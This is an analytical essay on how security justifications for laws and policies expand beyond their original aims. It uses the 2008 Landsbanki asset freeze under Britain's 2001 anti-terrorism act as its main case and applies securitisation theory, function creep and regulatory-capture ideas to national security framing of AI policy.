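# How security justifications expand beyond their original aims, and when this happens to AI safety measures

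## What counts as expansion of a security justification

Governments often defend a measure by saying it protects the state or its people from a serious threat. Some of these measures later serve other goals. For instance, a trade rule meant to keep weapons from an enemy may end up protecting a domestic industry, and critics then complain that the security justification has expanded. This complaint is now common about artificial intelligence, where governments cite security to justify export controls on chips, tests of new models and rules on what the state may buy. It can be hard to settle whether the complaint is right in a given case, as a British episode from the 2008 financial crisis shows.

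On 8 October 2008 the Treasury used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the British funds of Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank that had just gone into receivership. Landsbanki had taken deposits from British savers through its UK branch, Icesave. Iceland's government had guaranteed deposits in the bank's Icelandic branches but not those of savers abroad. *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) was made at 10.00 in the morning, took effect ten minutes later and reached Parliament at noon. Its legal basis was Part 2 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which Parliament had passed in about a month, following the attacks of 11 September.

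Iceland's ambassador told British members of Parliament that the choice of statute had made Icelanders feel branded as terrorists, in a letter reported in ICEIDA's *Iceland responds to UK Treasury Select Committee's report in a letter* (2009). Iceland's government also asked a London law firm whether it could get the order overturned, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Lovells UK Legal Office Advice to the Government of Iceland* (2009).

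The wording of the statute counts against treating the use of this anti-terrorism power on a bank as a textbook case of expansion. Section 4 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* (2001) lets the Treasury freeze funds when it reasonably believes that a foreign government or foreign resident has acted, or is likely to act, "to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy (or part of it)", or has threatened, or is likely to threaten, the life or property of UK nationals or residents. The Treasury relied on the economic ground alone. The House of Lords Select Committee on Merits of Statutory Instruments noted in its *Twenty-Ninth Report* (2008) that Part 2 of the Act, which includes section 4, contains no explicit reference to terrorism. Either an anti-terrorism measure had acquired a new purpose, or the Treasury had used a general emergency power with a misleading name for one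 of the purposes its drafters intended.

### Terms

A *security justification* is the claim that a measure is needed to protect a state, its people or something else from a serious threat. Political scientists call it securitisation when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival so that others will accept exceptional measures. The *original aim* of a measure is the purpose stated in its text and official record when it was adopted. Headlines and the measure's short title are poor guides to that purpose.

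*Expansion of aim* occurs when a measure adopted for one security purpose comes to serve a different goal. *Expansion of reach* occurs when a measure keeps its purpose but is applied to new people, goods or activities. Part 1 of the 2001 Act is a clear example of expansion of reach. The Privy Counsellor Review Committee's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Review* (2003) explains that police could already seize terrorist cash at the borders, and that Part 1 let them do so anywhere in the United Kingdom. The home secretary had appointed the committee, a panel of senior parliamentarians chaired by Lord Newton, to examine the Act.

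*Original breadth* means that the measure's text allowed the wider use from the start, even if its name or the debate around it suggested a narrower one. A *pretext* is a stated security reason that was not the real reason for acting. A pretext can be present on the first day, whereas expansion of aim takes time and doesn't require bad faith. For example, a minister may sincerely adopt a measure against one danger, and a successor may openly use it for another purpose.

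### Function creep

Writers on technology and surveillance call the spread of a system's uses "function creep". Hundreds of publications a year use the term, but the first paper devoted to analysing the concept was *The concept of function creep*, by the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021). He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The change is transformative because the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, and imperceptible because it looks like more of the same while it happens. It is contestable because people who didn't notice the change have had no occasion to argue about it.

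Koops asks why authors call some expansions "function creep" and others "innovation". Systems constantly acquire new uses, and calling every new use function creep would condemn most improvements along with the abuses. He argues that nobody can work out a suitable response to function creep without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. In his view, the new function is only part of the problem. Function creep differs from other expansions because people have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change is transformative, and so have not had the discussion it calls for.

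The term "function creep" is never a neutral description. Koops noted that it connotes slowness, invisibility and stealth, and he treated it as a move in a debate, by which the speaker asserts that an apparently smooth extension is really a break and demands that people discuss it. Anyone who uses the term therefore needs evidence both that the change was one of kind and that it escaped proper notice, since an opponent can accept either claim and reject the other.

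An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, objects that this view treats creep as an exception. On its account, the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and creep is how they normally operate. The objection is persuasive as a prediction, because people who build a flexible system should expect others to repurpose it. But it does not settle Koops's question, because a foreseeable change can still go through without discussion. The objection does help to show that some of the criticism belongs earlier. If a system or a legal power was open-ended from the outset, people should have argued about its limits when it was being designed.

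Koops's definition is also about data-processing systems, so it needs care when applied to law. A statute has a text and has usually been debated, so later readers can check what it was for. Even if the Landsbanki order was an abuse, it fits the definition poorly because it was not imperceptible. The Treasury published it the same day, and both Houses of Parliament approved it.

### A five-step test

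The following questions separate the possibilities, and they apply to an AI measure as well as to a bank freeze.

1. What was the original aim, going by the text and the official record?
2. What was the later use, and what goal did the people who ordered it give?
3. Did the text always allow that use? If so, the case is one of original breadth, and the complaint belongs with the drafting.
4. Had the threat changed, or what people knew about it? A measure that follows a moving threat may have kept its aim.
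5. Would the measure be justified on the new goal alone? If it would, the security label did little work. If it would not, the label is holding up a policy that could not stand without it.

The answers need not all point the same way. A use can be lawful under a broad text and still fail the fifth question.

### The test applied to the Landsbanki freeze

The original aim of Part 2 predates the attacks of 2001. According to the official explanatory notes, Part 2 replaced a section of the Emergency Laws (Re-enactments and Repeals) Act 1964 that already let Britain freeze the assets of foreign governments and residents who were acting to the detriment of its economy. Part 2 added threats to life or property as a ground for freezing assets. In 2008 the Treasury used the older, economic ground.

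The breadth of that inherited ground is less certain. The Privy Counsellor Review Committee traced the power to measures from early in the Second World War and thought that, in practice, its economic condition had meant the outbreak of armed hostilities. In the House of Lords debate of 28 November 2001, Lord Goodhart gave a still narrower reading (Hansard, 2001). He said the 1964 section let Britain block compliance when a foreign government ordered someone to hand over money, gold or securities. Outside that setting, he said, the same words became "extraordinarily wide". He imagined a Japanese carmaker choosing between Britain and Switzerland for a new plant. If the Swiss offered a tax holiday, that would be action to the detriment of the British economy, and in theory the Treasury could forbid payments to the Swiss government.

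Goodhart moved an amendment to insert the words "involving terrorism". The minister, Lord McIntosh of Haringey, opposed it, arguing that officials acting quickly could not always prove a terrorist link at the start, and that the power also had to cover wars and civil unrest. He added that governments had used the 1964 Act for sanctions against Iraq and Serbia, and that the amendment would rule out such use in future. He described the powers as "for use only in emergencies and in defence of national security". Goodhart remained dissatisfied, but he conceded that the clause was not meant to be limited to terrorism and withdrew the amendment without a vote. On this record, the original aim was to protect against serious foreign threats, including economic ones, and terrorism prompted the bill but was only one of several uses for the power.

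HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) gives the policy objective of the later use as "To avoid detriment to the UK economy." It says that Iceland was using the bank's assets to protect only Icelandic savers, to the severe detriment of British creditors. Nobody at the Treasury claimed that Landsbanki had anything to do with terrorism. Less than two weeks later, in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Landsbanki Freezing (Amendment) Order 2008* (2008), the Treasury promised Parliament a further paper on why the powers were "general emergency powers (not limited to the context of terrorism)". The later use was probably not a pretext, because a pretext needs a false reason and the Treasury stated its economic reason openly.

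On its face, the text always allowed this. The better argument for expansion rests on McIntosh's assurances. His examples were wars, unrest and hostile states, not failing banks, and he told peers that international trade law would stop ministers from using the power as an illegitimate tool to protect British businesses. A peer who relied on those words might fairly have been surprised in 2008. But when Viscount Goschen complained that the clause did not mention national security, McIntosh replied that the drafting was more helpful than the bare phrase because "we have spelt out what national security means". The clause included harm to any part of the economy. The assurance that the power was for national security was supposed to limit the clause, but its meaning depended on the clause's own wording.

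In 2003 the Privy Counsellor Review Committee reported that the government had never used Part 2, that existing orders based on United Nations resolutions already dealt with terrorist funds, and that the provisions were "intended for much wider use". It recommended that new terrorism legislation cover the freezing of terrorist assets, and that the wider power be reconsidered separately in a law about emergencies. It said Part 2 should then lapse. Part 2 did not lapse, and section 4 still has the same two grounds.

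The threat had changed, but it was still of a kind the statute covered. In 2001 the peers had not discussed the collapse of a foreign bank with large British deposits, but the collapse fitted section 4's description of harm to the British economy through the action of a foreign government. If the statute had covered only terrorism, a bank failure would have fallen outside its aim however circumstances changed in 2008.

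The goal of protecting depositors plainly needed no security justification, but the case for using a freeze to achieve it is weaker. In the same days, the Treasury used an ordinary banking statute, the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008, to move retail deposits out of two British subsidiaries of Icelandic banks, and the Select Committee on Merits of Statutory Instruments discussed the two sets of measures side by side. That route was presumably harder for Icesave, which was a branch of the Icelandic bank itself. The Treasury also argued for the freeze without relying on security, saying that excluding savers by nationality broke the rules of the European Economic Area. But the impact assessment for the freeze put no figure on costs and deferred estimating them until the position of British creditors was clearer. A Commons committee later took the view that the freeze had made Britain an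 active participant in Iceland's financial turmoil, which ICEIDA reported with evident approval.

The Landsbanki freeze is therefore best classed as original breadth. The Treasury also kept it narrow. HM Treasury's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2008), issued nine days after the order, clarified that the freeze did not cover the funds of other Icelandic banks. Landsbanki (2009) welcomed the lifting of the freeze the following June, well within the two-year limit. This does not make the Icelandic grievance unreasonable, because a statute's name can harm people whom its text treats as ordinary debtors. A legislature that puts a general power into an anti-terrorism act is partly responsible for that harm. Lord Elton made a related objection in 2001, arguing that emergency legislation should be limited to the emergency because Parliament barely considers what it passes so quickly.

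### What each kind of evidence can establish

A case history like this one shows who adopted what, what they said at the time, and what came later, but one case cannot show how common the pattern is. It can also rule out an explanation, as the 1964 Act rules out the idea that the economic ground was an afterthought to the war on terror.

Counts show how officials use a power, but whether that use is an expansion depends on what the law originally allowed. Part 3 of the same Act let public bodies pass information to criminal investigators. Figures obtained by the Privy Counsellor Review Committee show that the Inland Revenue, the tax authority, made 19,909 disclosures under Part 3 between January 2002 and September 2003, of which 701, about 4 per cent, concerned terrorism. Part 3 covered all crime from the beginning, so the low share doesn't show that an anti-terrorism power had drifted into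 ordinary policing. Ministers had put the proposal into a general crime bill in January 2001, dropped it after opposition in the Lords, and revived it after the September 11 attacks. A single event can also distort the counts. Sex offences made up 46 per cent of disclosures mainly because of one national police operation, and without it their share would have been under 20 per cent. Counts of delayed-notice warrants, which allow American searches that the occupant learns of only afterwards, also need to be checked against the text of the law.

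Experiments can isolate how a security label affects public opinion. A researcher can describe the same asset freeze to two random groups, mention terrorism to only one, and compare their support. The difference measures the label's effect but does not show whether officials chose the label to produce it.

Court rulings show the legal limits of a security power. In a case about asset freezes that ministers had imposed without parliamentary scrutiny, the UK Supreme Court sharply contrasted those freezes with orders under Part 2 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which the Treasury must keep under review, which are time-limited, and which both Houses must approve. The ruling is good evidence about safeguards but weaker evidence about aims, since a court that upholds an order has found it lawful, and an order can be lawful because the legislature wrote the law too broadly.

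## Securitisation theory and its critics

Securitisation theory is an attempt to explain why legislatures and publics accept exceptional measures, as Parliament did when it hurried the 2001 Act through. Many scholars who argue that security claims tend to spread start from this theory, but it explains the first claim much better than what happens afterwards.

### The Copenhagen School's account

Securitisation theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around the political scientists Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) argues that "security" is a speech act, meaning that saying the word is itself an act, like making a bet or naming a ship. A state representative who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. The word has this effect because its history ties it to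 war and the defence of sovereignty, so it suggests a problem that could end the state's independence. Such a problem has to come first, because no other question will matter if the state fails to solve it.

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built this into a fuller framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The process has three steps:

1. An actor, usually a political leader, says that something threatens the survival of a *referent object*, the thing in need of protection. This is traditionally the state, but it can be a nation's identity or the environment.
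2. An audience whose consent matters accepts the claim.
3. The actor can then take measures that the normal rules would have prevented.

Asylum is a common case study. *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) describes how leaders present asylum seekers as a threat to the state's sovereignty and identity. If voters agree, the government can deploy the military or set aside its international commitments.

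The first step alone is a *securitising move*, which audiences sometimes reject. In the 1998 book, an issue counts as securitised only once the audience accepts the claim, but the book is less clear about whether exceptional measures must also follow. In *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures* (2016), Rita Floyd found passages supporting both views. On her reading, acceptance makes the issue securitised, and the securitisation is "successful" if exceptional measures follow, whether or not the threat is averted.

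Floyd thought scholars should stop imposing this benchmark on practitioners. She proposed calling a securitisation successful when an actor names a threat, the actor or a subordinate then behaves differently, and the actor cites that same threat to justify the change. The last condition helps in tracing aims, because an official who later uses the same power but cites a different danger has made a new claim, which people can judge separately. But the condition relies on the actor's stated reason, so a pretext would satisfy it.

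### Why the label attracts new users

Wæver wrote that power holders can always try to securitise an issue to gain control over it. Labelling an issue a security problem gives it priority over other business and gives those handling it discretion over the means. Both are useful even to people with no interest in the original threat, so the theory predicts that other groups will try to describe their own concerns as security problems.

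Wæver used the end of the Cold War as an example. During the 1980s, security establishments had been suspicious of talk about "non-military" security because it implied that the armed forces were getting too much of the money. They became more receptive around 1989. Late that year *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, ran a special issue with articles on the economy, the environment, migration and drugs. Wæver thought that the establishments were looking for new problems to stay relevant. Environmental activists also wanted the security label, because it signals danger and sets priorities.

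Wæver advised environmental activists against calling the environment a security issue. Security thinking assumes an opponent with hostile intentions, whereas most environmental damage is unintentional. The label also favours centralised state responses and encourages people to look for a culprit abroad when they are contributing to the problem themselves. He preferred to treat the environment as part of economic policy. More generally, he favoured *desecuritisation*, moving an issue from exceptional treatment back into ordinary politics.

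Wæver's main case of desecuritisation was Cold War Europe. Communist governments regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as a danger, which gave them grounds to suppress it. Western supporters of détente tried to remove those grounds by making the governments feel safer. In 1989 the security claim stopped working. Wæver argues that the regimes had lost support within their own elites, and nobody was willing to call for order. A security justification can therefore narrow through negotiation, or collapse when the people who used to invoke it no longer believe in it.

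The theory is much less useful for explaining measures whose aims change after adoption. When the Treasury froze Landsbanki's funds, it did not have to persuade anyone that Britain's survival was at stake, because it already had the power to freeze them. The theory fits function creep even less well, because a securitising move can only work if an audience hears it, and function creep goes largely unnoticed. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, reaches a similar conclusion about AI. It finds that the theory explains well how AI got onto the security agenda, but explains little about how institutions then translated the threat into practice.

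The success rate of securitising moves is also hard to estimate, because researchers have mostly studied the ones that succeeded. In *When Securitization Fails* (2011), Mark Salter complained that the theory had no coherent model of failure. The published cases can show that the security label is powerful in some settings, but they can't show how often it works.

### Context, routine and narrowness

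Balzacq (2011), in *Securitization Theory*, objected that the Copenhagen School made securitisation too similar to a ceremony such as a wedding, where saying the right words in the right circumstances is enough. He preferred to treat it as persuasion, in which speakers choose metaphors, emotions, stereotypes and sometimes lies to suit a particular audience, and the result depends on the occasion and the speaker's authority.

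A security claim may also have more than one audience. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* cites Paul Roe's work on Britain's 2003 decision to invade Iraq, when Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but won the vote in Parliament. Roe distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. This distinction matters for the expansion of security measures because a statute stays in force after the public has changed its mind or lost interest.

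Gad and Petersen (2011), in *Concepts of politics in securitization studies*, replied that Balzacq had misrepresented Wæver. In their reading, Wæver never thought that a speaker could impose a threat on a passive audience, and the act remains incomplete until others respond. They are probably right about what Wæver intended. But Wæver also wrote in his 1995 chapter that something is by definition a security problem when elites declare it to be one, so Balzacq's criticism has some basis in the text.

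Didier Bigo goes further and doubts that speech is the right thing to study. Bigo, a leading figure in what scholars call the Paris School, studies police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. Through their daily work, these professionals come to treat migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one "security continuum" and handle them with the same tools. This can happen without any minister announcing an existential threat. Balzacq found something similar in the European Union, where links between databases widened the reach of security work and gradually turned some other officials into security professionals.

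Floyd reports that Wæver answered this criticism by asking how anyone can know that these routines are security at all, if observers recognise security by the form of the claim. The question is fair, since without some test every passport check would count. Still, Bigo's account is the better guide to what happens once officials are using a measure every day and nobody is making speeches about it, while the Copenhagen account better explains how the measure came to be adopted.

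McDonald thought the theory too narrow in three respects. It focuses on the speech of dominant actors and so misses images and bureaucratic practice. It covers only the moment of intervention, though people can build up a sense of threat over years. And it defines security only in terms of threats, when some communities understand it as a positive goal, for instance one that includes the needs of immigrants. Wæver would resist the last point, as he had already warned that a concept that covers everything desirable becomes empty. McDonald wanted to keep the framework as one part of a broader study. His criticism about timing is the most serious for expansion, because a theory about a single moment cannot capture an aim that shifts gradually.

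### Real threats and Floyd's criteria

Another problem is that the theory gives no way to tell a sound security claim from an inflated one. It covers how people come to treat something as a threat, but not whether they are right. Yet telling whether a measure has adapted to a changing threat or acquired a new aim requires some judgement about the threat itself.

Floyd accepts that judgement as unavoidable. In *The Morality of Security* (2019) she points out that the public wants two things at once. After two men murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in London in May 2013, critics blamed the security services for failing to prevent it. Two weeks later, newspapers published Edward Snowden's leaks on mass surveillance, and there was an outcry about how much the services were doing. Floyd wanted principles for deciding when exceptional measures are justified, and modelled them on just war theory, the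 long tradition of argument about when and how states may fight. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, sets out eleven criteria:

| Stage | Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | There is an objective threat to the survival or essential character of the referent object |
| Starting | Just referent | The referent object is a human being, or meets or contributes to basic human needs |
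| Starting | Right intention | The actor sincerely intends to protect the referent object it named |
| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good of removing that threat exceeds the expected harm |
| Starting | Chance of success | Securitisation has better prospects than less harmful alternatives |
| Conducting | Proportionality | The measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat that prompted them |
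| Conducting | Necessity | The measures are effective, aim at the least overall harm, and hurt the referent object less than abandoning securitisation would |
| Conducting | Discrimination | Officials respect a limited number of relevant human rights |
| Ending | Timing | A just securitisation ends once the original threat and related new ones are gone; an unjust one ends immediately |
| Ending | Action | Ideally the actor announces the end publicly; the security language and measures stop at once |
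| Ending | Long-term aim | The actor takes restorative steps, so that the securitisation does not return |

Meeting the first five criteria makes securitisation permissible but not obligatory. In her later work, *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd argues that it becomes obligatory only after plausible and less harmful alternatives have failed. Once the timing condition holds, however, the actor has a duty to end securitisation.

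These criteria separate cases that critics tend to group together. A pretext fails the right intention criterion. A measure whose aims expand fails the proportionality test for conduct, even if the original threat is still as serious, because it no longer aims only at that threat. A measure that outlives its threat breaches the timing rule, even if it was just when it began, because Floyd judges the ending separately. The word "related" would allow a government to keep an emergency power for a connected danger that is also existential, but not because the power had proved convenient for something else.

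The legal scholar Fiona de Londras doubted that securitisation theory covers the measures most likely to persist. Seventeen days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged every member state to change its criminal law on terrorist financing and set up a committee to monitor them. Later resolutions added duties on passenger data and biometric databases. None of these measures was meant to be temporary. If securitisation means exceptional measures, then permanent laws and standing committees do not count as securitisation, and criteria for ending emergencies do not apply to them.

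Floyd largely conceded the point. She had begun with the most harmful measures because they are the hardest to justify, and she agreed that routine security management needs its own principles, probably centred on fair procedure and public consent. She thought winding down the counter-terrorism apparatus would be politically difficult but not impossible. This is a large concession because many of the measures that people accuse of expanding, including Part 2 of the 2001 Act, are ordinary statutes with no end date.

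Ian Loader, a criminologist, raised the more practical worry that people who believe they face an emergency will not stop to work through a list of moral tests, and may deny that they are securitising anything. Floyd answered that there is usually more time than this suggests. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown becoming law. She also noted that governments often abuse just war language, but that it still gives the public a way to hold them to account.

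### Securing the nation or securing humanity

The choice of referent object affects which measures seem reasonable. In *Existential Security*, Nathan Sears (2020) argued that policy on dangers such as human extinction should take humankind as its referent object. He applied Buzan and Wæver's term *macrosecuritisation*, which they had used for security claims on a scale larger than the state, to threats to everyone. He contrasted it with *national securitisation*, in which each state seeks to protect itself, usually from another state.

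Sears died in 2023, soon after finishing a dissertation on why states so often fail to act against threats to humanity. Its abstract appears in a memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He studied attempts to place atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI from 2014. He argues that the great powers decide the outcome, because no world authority can speak or act for humanity. They may agree on extraordinary measures when they see a common danger, but if they see it mainly as a matter of national security, each fears its rivals more than the shared threat.

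Sears found that failure recurs and named three influences on which account wins: the stability of the balance of power, the strength of the domestic groups pressing each view, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) are bleaker in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, concluding that every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far.

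It is less certain that the framing causes the failure. Rivalry between great powers could produce both the national security language and the lack of cooperation, in which case better language would change little. Sears's own first variable, the balance of power, supports this possibility. The finding is also somewhat circular, because he counts a macrosecuritisation as failed when states do not do enough to reduce the danger.

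Including everyone does not make humanity a safe referent object either. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask in their subtitle whether the idea would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Wæver's argument about elites is a reason to take the question seriously. If a threat to one state can justify exceptional powers, a threat to the whole species could justify greater ones, and the people claiming to speak for humanity might not be accountable to anyone in particular.

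### The dispute over advanced AI

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that AI far more capable than humans would soon arrive. He argued that this was a matter of national security, that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that the government would end up running the effort. Critics who had read Sears recognised the national account in it. By one count, "national security" appears 31 times in the essay and "humanity" 6 times, and the danger it describes most vividly is an adversary stealing the technology. The critics argue that such writing helps bring about the race it describes, because a government that believes its survival depends on being first will find it very hard to accept a pause or a joint project with its rival.

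Aschenbrenner also considered the danger from AI itself, arguing that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make the systems safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would not. His critics doubt that a government would use the lead that way, and point out that the Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's bomb effort had failed. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the United States and China could reach an agreement. If they could, a national frame may rule out the best option; otherwise it does much less harm, and a lead may be the only way to gain time.

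Another case for the national security frame does not depend on winning a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends the frame as the most effective way to approach AI's challenges, because states already have experience with other technologies that have both civilian and catastrophic military uses. That experience covers deterrence and misuse by non-state groups. On deterrence, the paper describes states restraining one another's AI projects through mutual threats of sabotage. Security agencies have the staff, secrecy and political standing to act on such dangers, and some people worried about AI safety support the frame simply because they see no other route to strong measures.

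Security framing can also support modest safety rules that do not depend on an enemy or a race. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legal regime for incidents involving AI systems already in public use, so that a government agency could monitor threats and respond quickly. It groups frontier AI development with civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, and bases each part of the proposal on rules in such fields.

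The same language can be used equally well against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they turn choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival. The paper found this language throughout the major AI companies' submissions on the federal government's AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that policies promoting "technological dynamism and open markets" best serve the country's economic and national security interests. Wæver's theory would predict this. The companies may well believe what they wrote, but the security label also gives priority to policies they wanted anyway.

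The aim of a safety measure can therefore change while officials still justify it as "security". If they adopt a rule to protect people from a dangerous system, and later defend it as a way to keep their country's developers ahead, both the referent object and the threat have changed. By the definitions used here, that is expansion of aim.

Security language about AI also varies more than the dispute over Aschenbrenner suggests. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts, including his essay, from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Some government texts named adversaries and called for urgent action. Others described risks that regulators could manage, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly did. The technical organisations tended to describe a danger to all humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and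 Bas Graells favour risk management within ordinary policymaking, which they expect to last longer and to make cooperation easier. Their evidence for this preference is limited because they chose texts that discussed AI as a risk or security matter, and studied the wording rather than the policies' effects.

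## How interests and institutions add goals to security measures

Economists and political scientists who study regulation have written much more than securitisation theorists about what happens to a measure after it is adopted, though most of their work is not specifically about security. It suggests that private interests, leftover crisis powers and the difficulty of passing new laws can all lead to new goals for an existing measure.

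### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed federal regulations for the US Council on Wage and Price Stability. Yandle recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of the regulators he had expected to teach economics already knew it, and that some industries facing costly rules were afraid he would get rid of those rules. He explained this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists, whose churches opposed drinking, supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. Regulators also liked the laws because they were easy to administer.

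Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that lasting social regulation needs both Baptists, who give politicians a public reason to act, and bootleggers, who put some of their expected profits into politics. Bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. For example, they would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, because it would hurt their own sales. Yandle's prize example was a 1977 clean air law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive pollution-control devices, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated the law, and so did groups tied to the dirtier coal of the eastern United States.

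An industry can also attach a new cause to an existing measure. In the late 1990s, members of Congress from oil-producing areas attacked the tax subsidy for ethanol made from corn. The National Corn Growers Association began promoting ethanol as a remedy for global warming, federal officials took up the argument, and the subsidy survived with the same beneficiaries and an additional goal. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by an economist who had served in several administrations, finds that the moral arguments that win vary dramatically from one administration to the next. When national security is the winning argument, firms will probably use it. For example, a steelmaker losing sales to foreign mills has good reason to endorse a defence planner's case for a tariff.

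The theory is easy to apply too freely. Yandle remarked that once people have heard it, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. Almost every rule benefits some firm, but this does not show that the firm caused the rule or that the rule is bad. Regulatory capture, in which an industry bends a regulator to its own ends, is similarly hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, note that generations of research have mostly produced correlations. Under a strict definition, proving capture requires evidence that regulators abandoned the public interest at an industry's behest. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* points out that probably no case meets this standard without controversy.

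That standard is too strict here, because a security rule can acquire a commercial goal even if nobody has captured the agency. The scrubber law suggests a more practical check, to look for a feature of the rule that helps an industry but does nothing for the stated aim.

### The ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued that wars and depressions leave government permanently more powerful. In *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (1985), he described a pattern in which government expands suddenly in a crisis and then retreats a long way, but not as far as the level it would have reached without the crisis. He was less interested in spending than in the range of economic decisions that government controls. For example, a government that drafts soldiers takes on a new kind of power, while one that hires more soldiers at market wages only does more of what it did before.

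Higgs gave separate explanations for why government expands in a crisis and why it only partly retreats afterward. In an emergency people want the government to act quickly, but their support falls as the costs mount. Commands hide costs that taxes would reveal. A conscript on low pay, for instance, bears much of the cost of his own service, which never appears on anyone's tax bill. After the crisis, agencies and their clients defend what they have gained, but Higgs thought this could not explain lasting changes in court doctrine and legislation. He put more weight on ideology. People who have lived under emergency controls find that the worst predictions did not come true, and some have benefited from the controls, so they object less the next time.

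One of Higgs's examples shows how a leftover power can gain a new aim. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the president regulate or prohibit dealings in gold and foreign exchange, and Woodrow Wilson used it to stop unlicensed gold exports during the First World War. In March 1933, in peacetime, Franklin Roosevelt relied on the same act to close the country's banks, the first of several steps that took the United States off the gold standard. Three days later, Congress amended the act to cover any national emergency the president declared. This was expansion of aim, because the danger in 1933 was a banking panic and involved no enemy. Higgs also cites the economist Murray Weidenbaum's observation that the federal government began using its purchasing rules to promote social and economic goals during the New Deal and the Second World War, and was still doing so decades later.

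Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, used American figures since 1800 to test the idea that crises permanently raise government spending. Spending appeared to ratchet upwards after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. But after he accounted for war-related spending and for how each year's figure tends to follow the last, only the First World War and the Depression stood out clearly. Both coincided closely with a rise in the underlying growth rate of spending early in the twentieth century, so something other than crises may have caused the increase. Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, takes a more favourable view of the evidence for permanent increases in the size of the public sector.

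In a later reply to critics, the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complained that economists had mistaken his claim for one about spending. He pointed to the ambitious Americans who served in wartime Washington and went back to their law offices and classrooms with contacts and beliefs that influenced foreign policy for decades. That influence would not appear in budget data. He is right that spending is a poor measure of power, but a claim about attitudes is much harder to refute than one about spending. The ratchet also does not change a power's aim on its own, since a government may keep a wartime power only to use it in the next war. For a single statute, it is easier to check whether the legislature repealed it, narrowed it or let it lapse. Britain's Parliament has done none of these with Part 2 of the 2001 Act.

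### Layering and conversion

The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, describe how institutions change while appearing to stay in place. *Layering* means adding new rules to existing ones, as Congress did in 1933 when it attached peacetime emergencies to a wartime act. *Conversion* means leaving the rules formally as they are but interpreting or applying them for a new purpose. They distinguish both from *drift*, in which changing circumstances alter the effect of an unchanged rule, and *displacement*, in which new rules replace the old ones. They expect the type of change to depend on how easily opponents can block it and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule:

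| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents can easily block change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Opponents cannot easily block change** | Displacement | Conversion |

Conversion is often the work of people whom Mahoney and Thelen call opportunists, who have no particular attachment to a rule but find it easier to use than to fight. In the early 1980s, for example, France's Socialist government passed laws to strengthen trade unions. Employers exploited ambiguities in the laws to set up forms of worker representation within their own firms, which competed with the unions and weakened them further. A law's supporters can also benefit from a broad reading of it. In 1964 the US Congress created a deliberately weak commission to enforce equal opportunity in employment. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly enough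 to make it strong. In the terms used here, that was closer to expansion of reach.

Officials can convert a rule to a new purpose only if its wording is broad enough, so conversion overlaps with original breadth. People then disagree about how broadly the drafters meant the rule to apply, as they did over the Landsbanki freeze.

Giovanni Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, objects that theories of this kind can make institutions look too easy to change. They explain much more about how people remake rules than about when rules constrain people. He identifies two conditions that help a rule hold. The first is a shared understanding of its categories, strong enough that others disapprove when someone reinterprets them. The second is control over the timing of reform, which lets the rule's defenders delay it until public interest has faded. Security law is particularly weak on the first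 condition, because "national security" lacks the settled meaning of a category like "bank" or "army".

### An illustrative cost model

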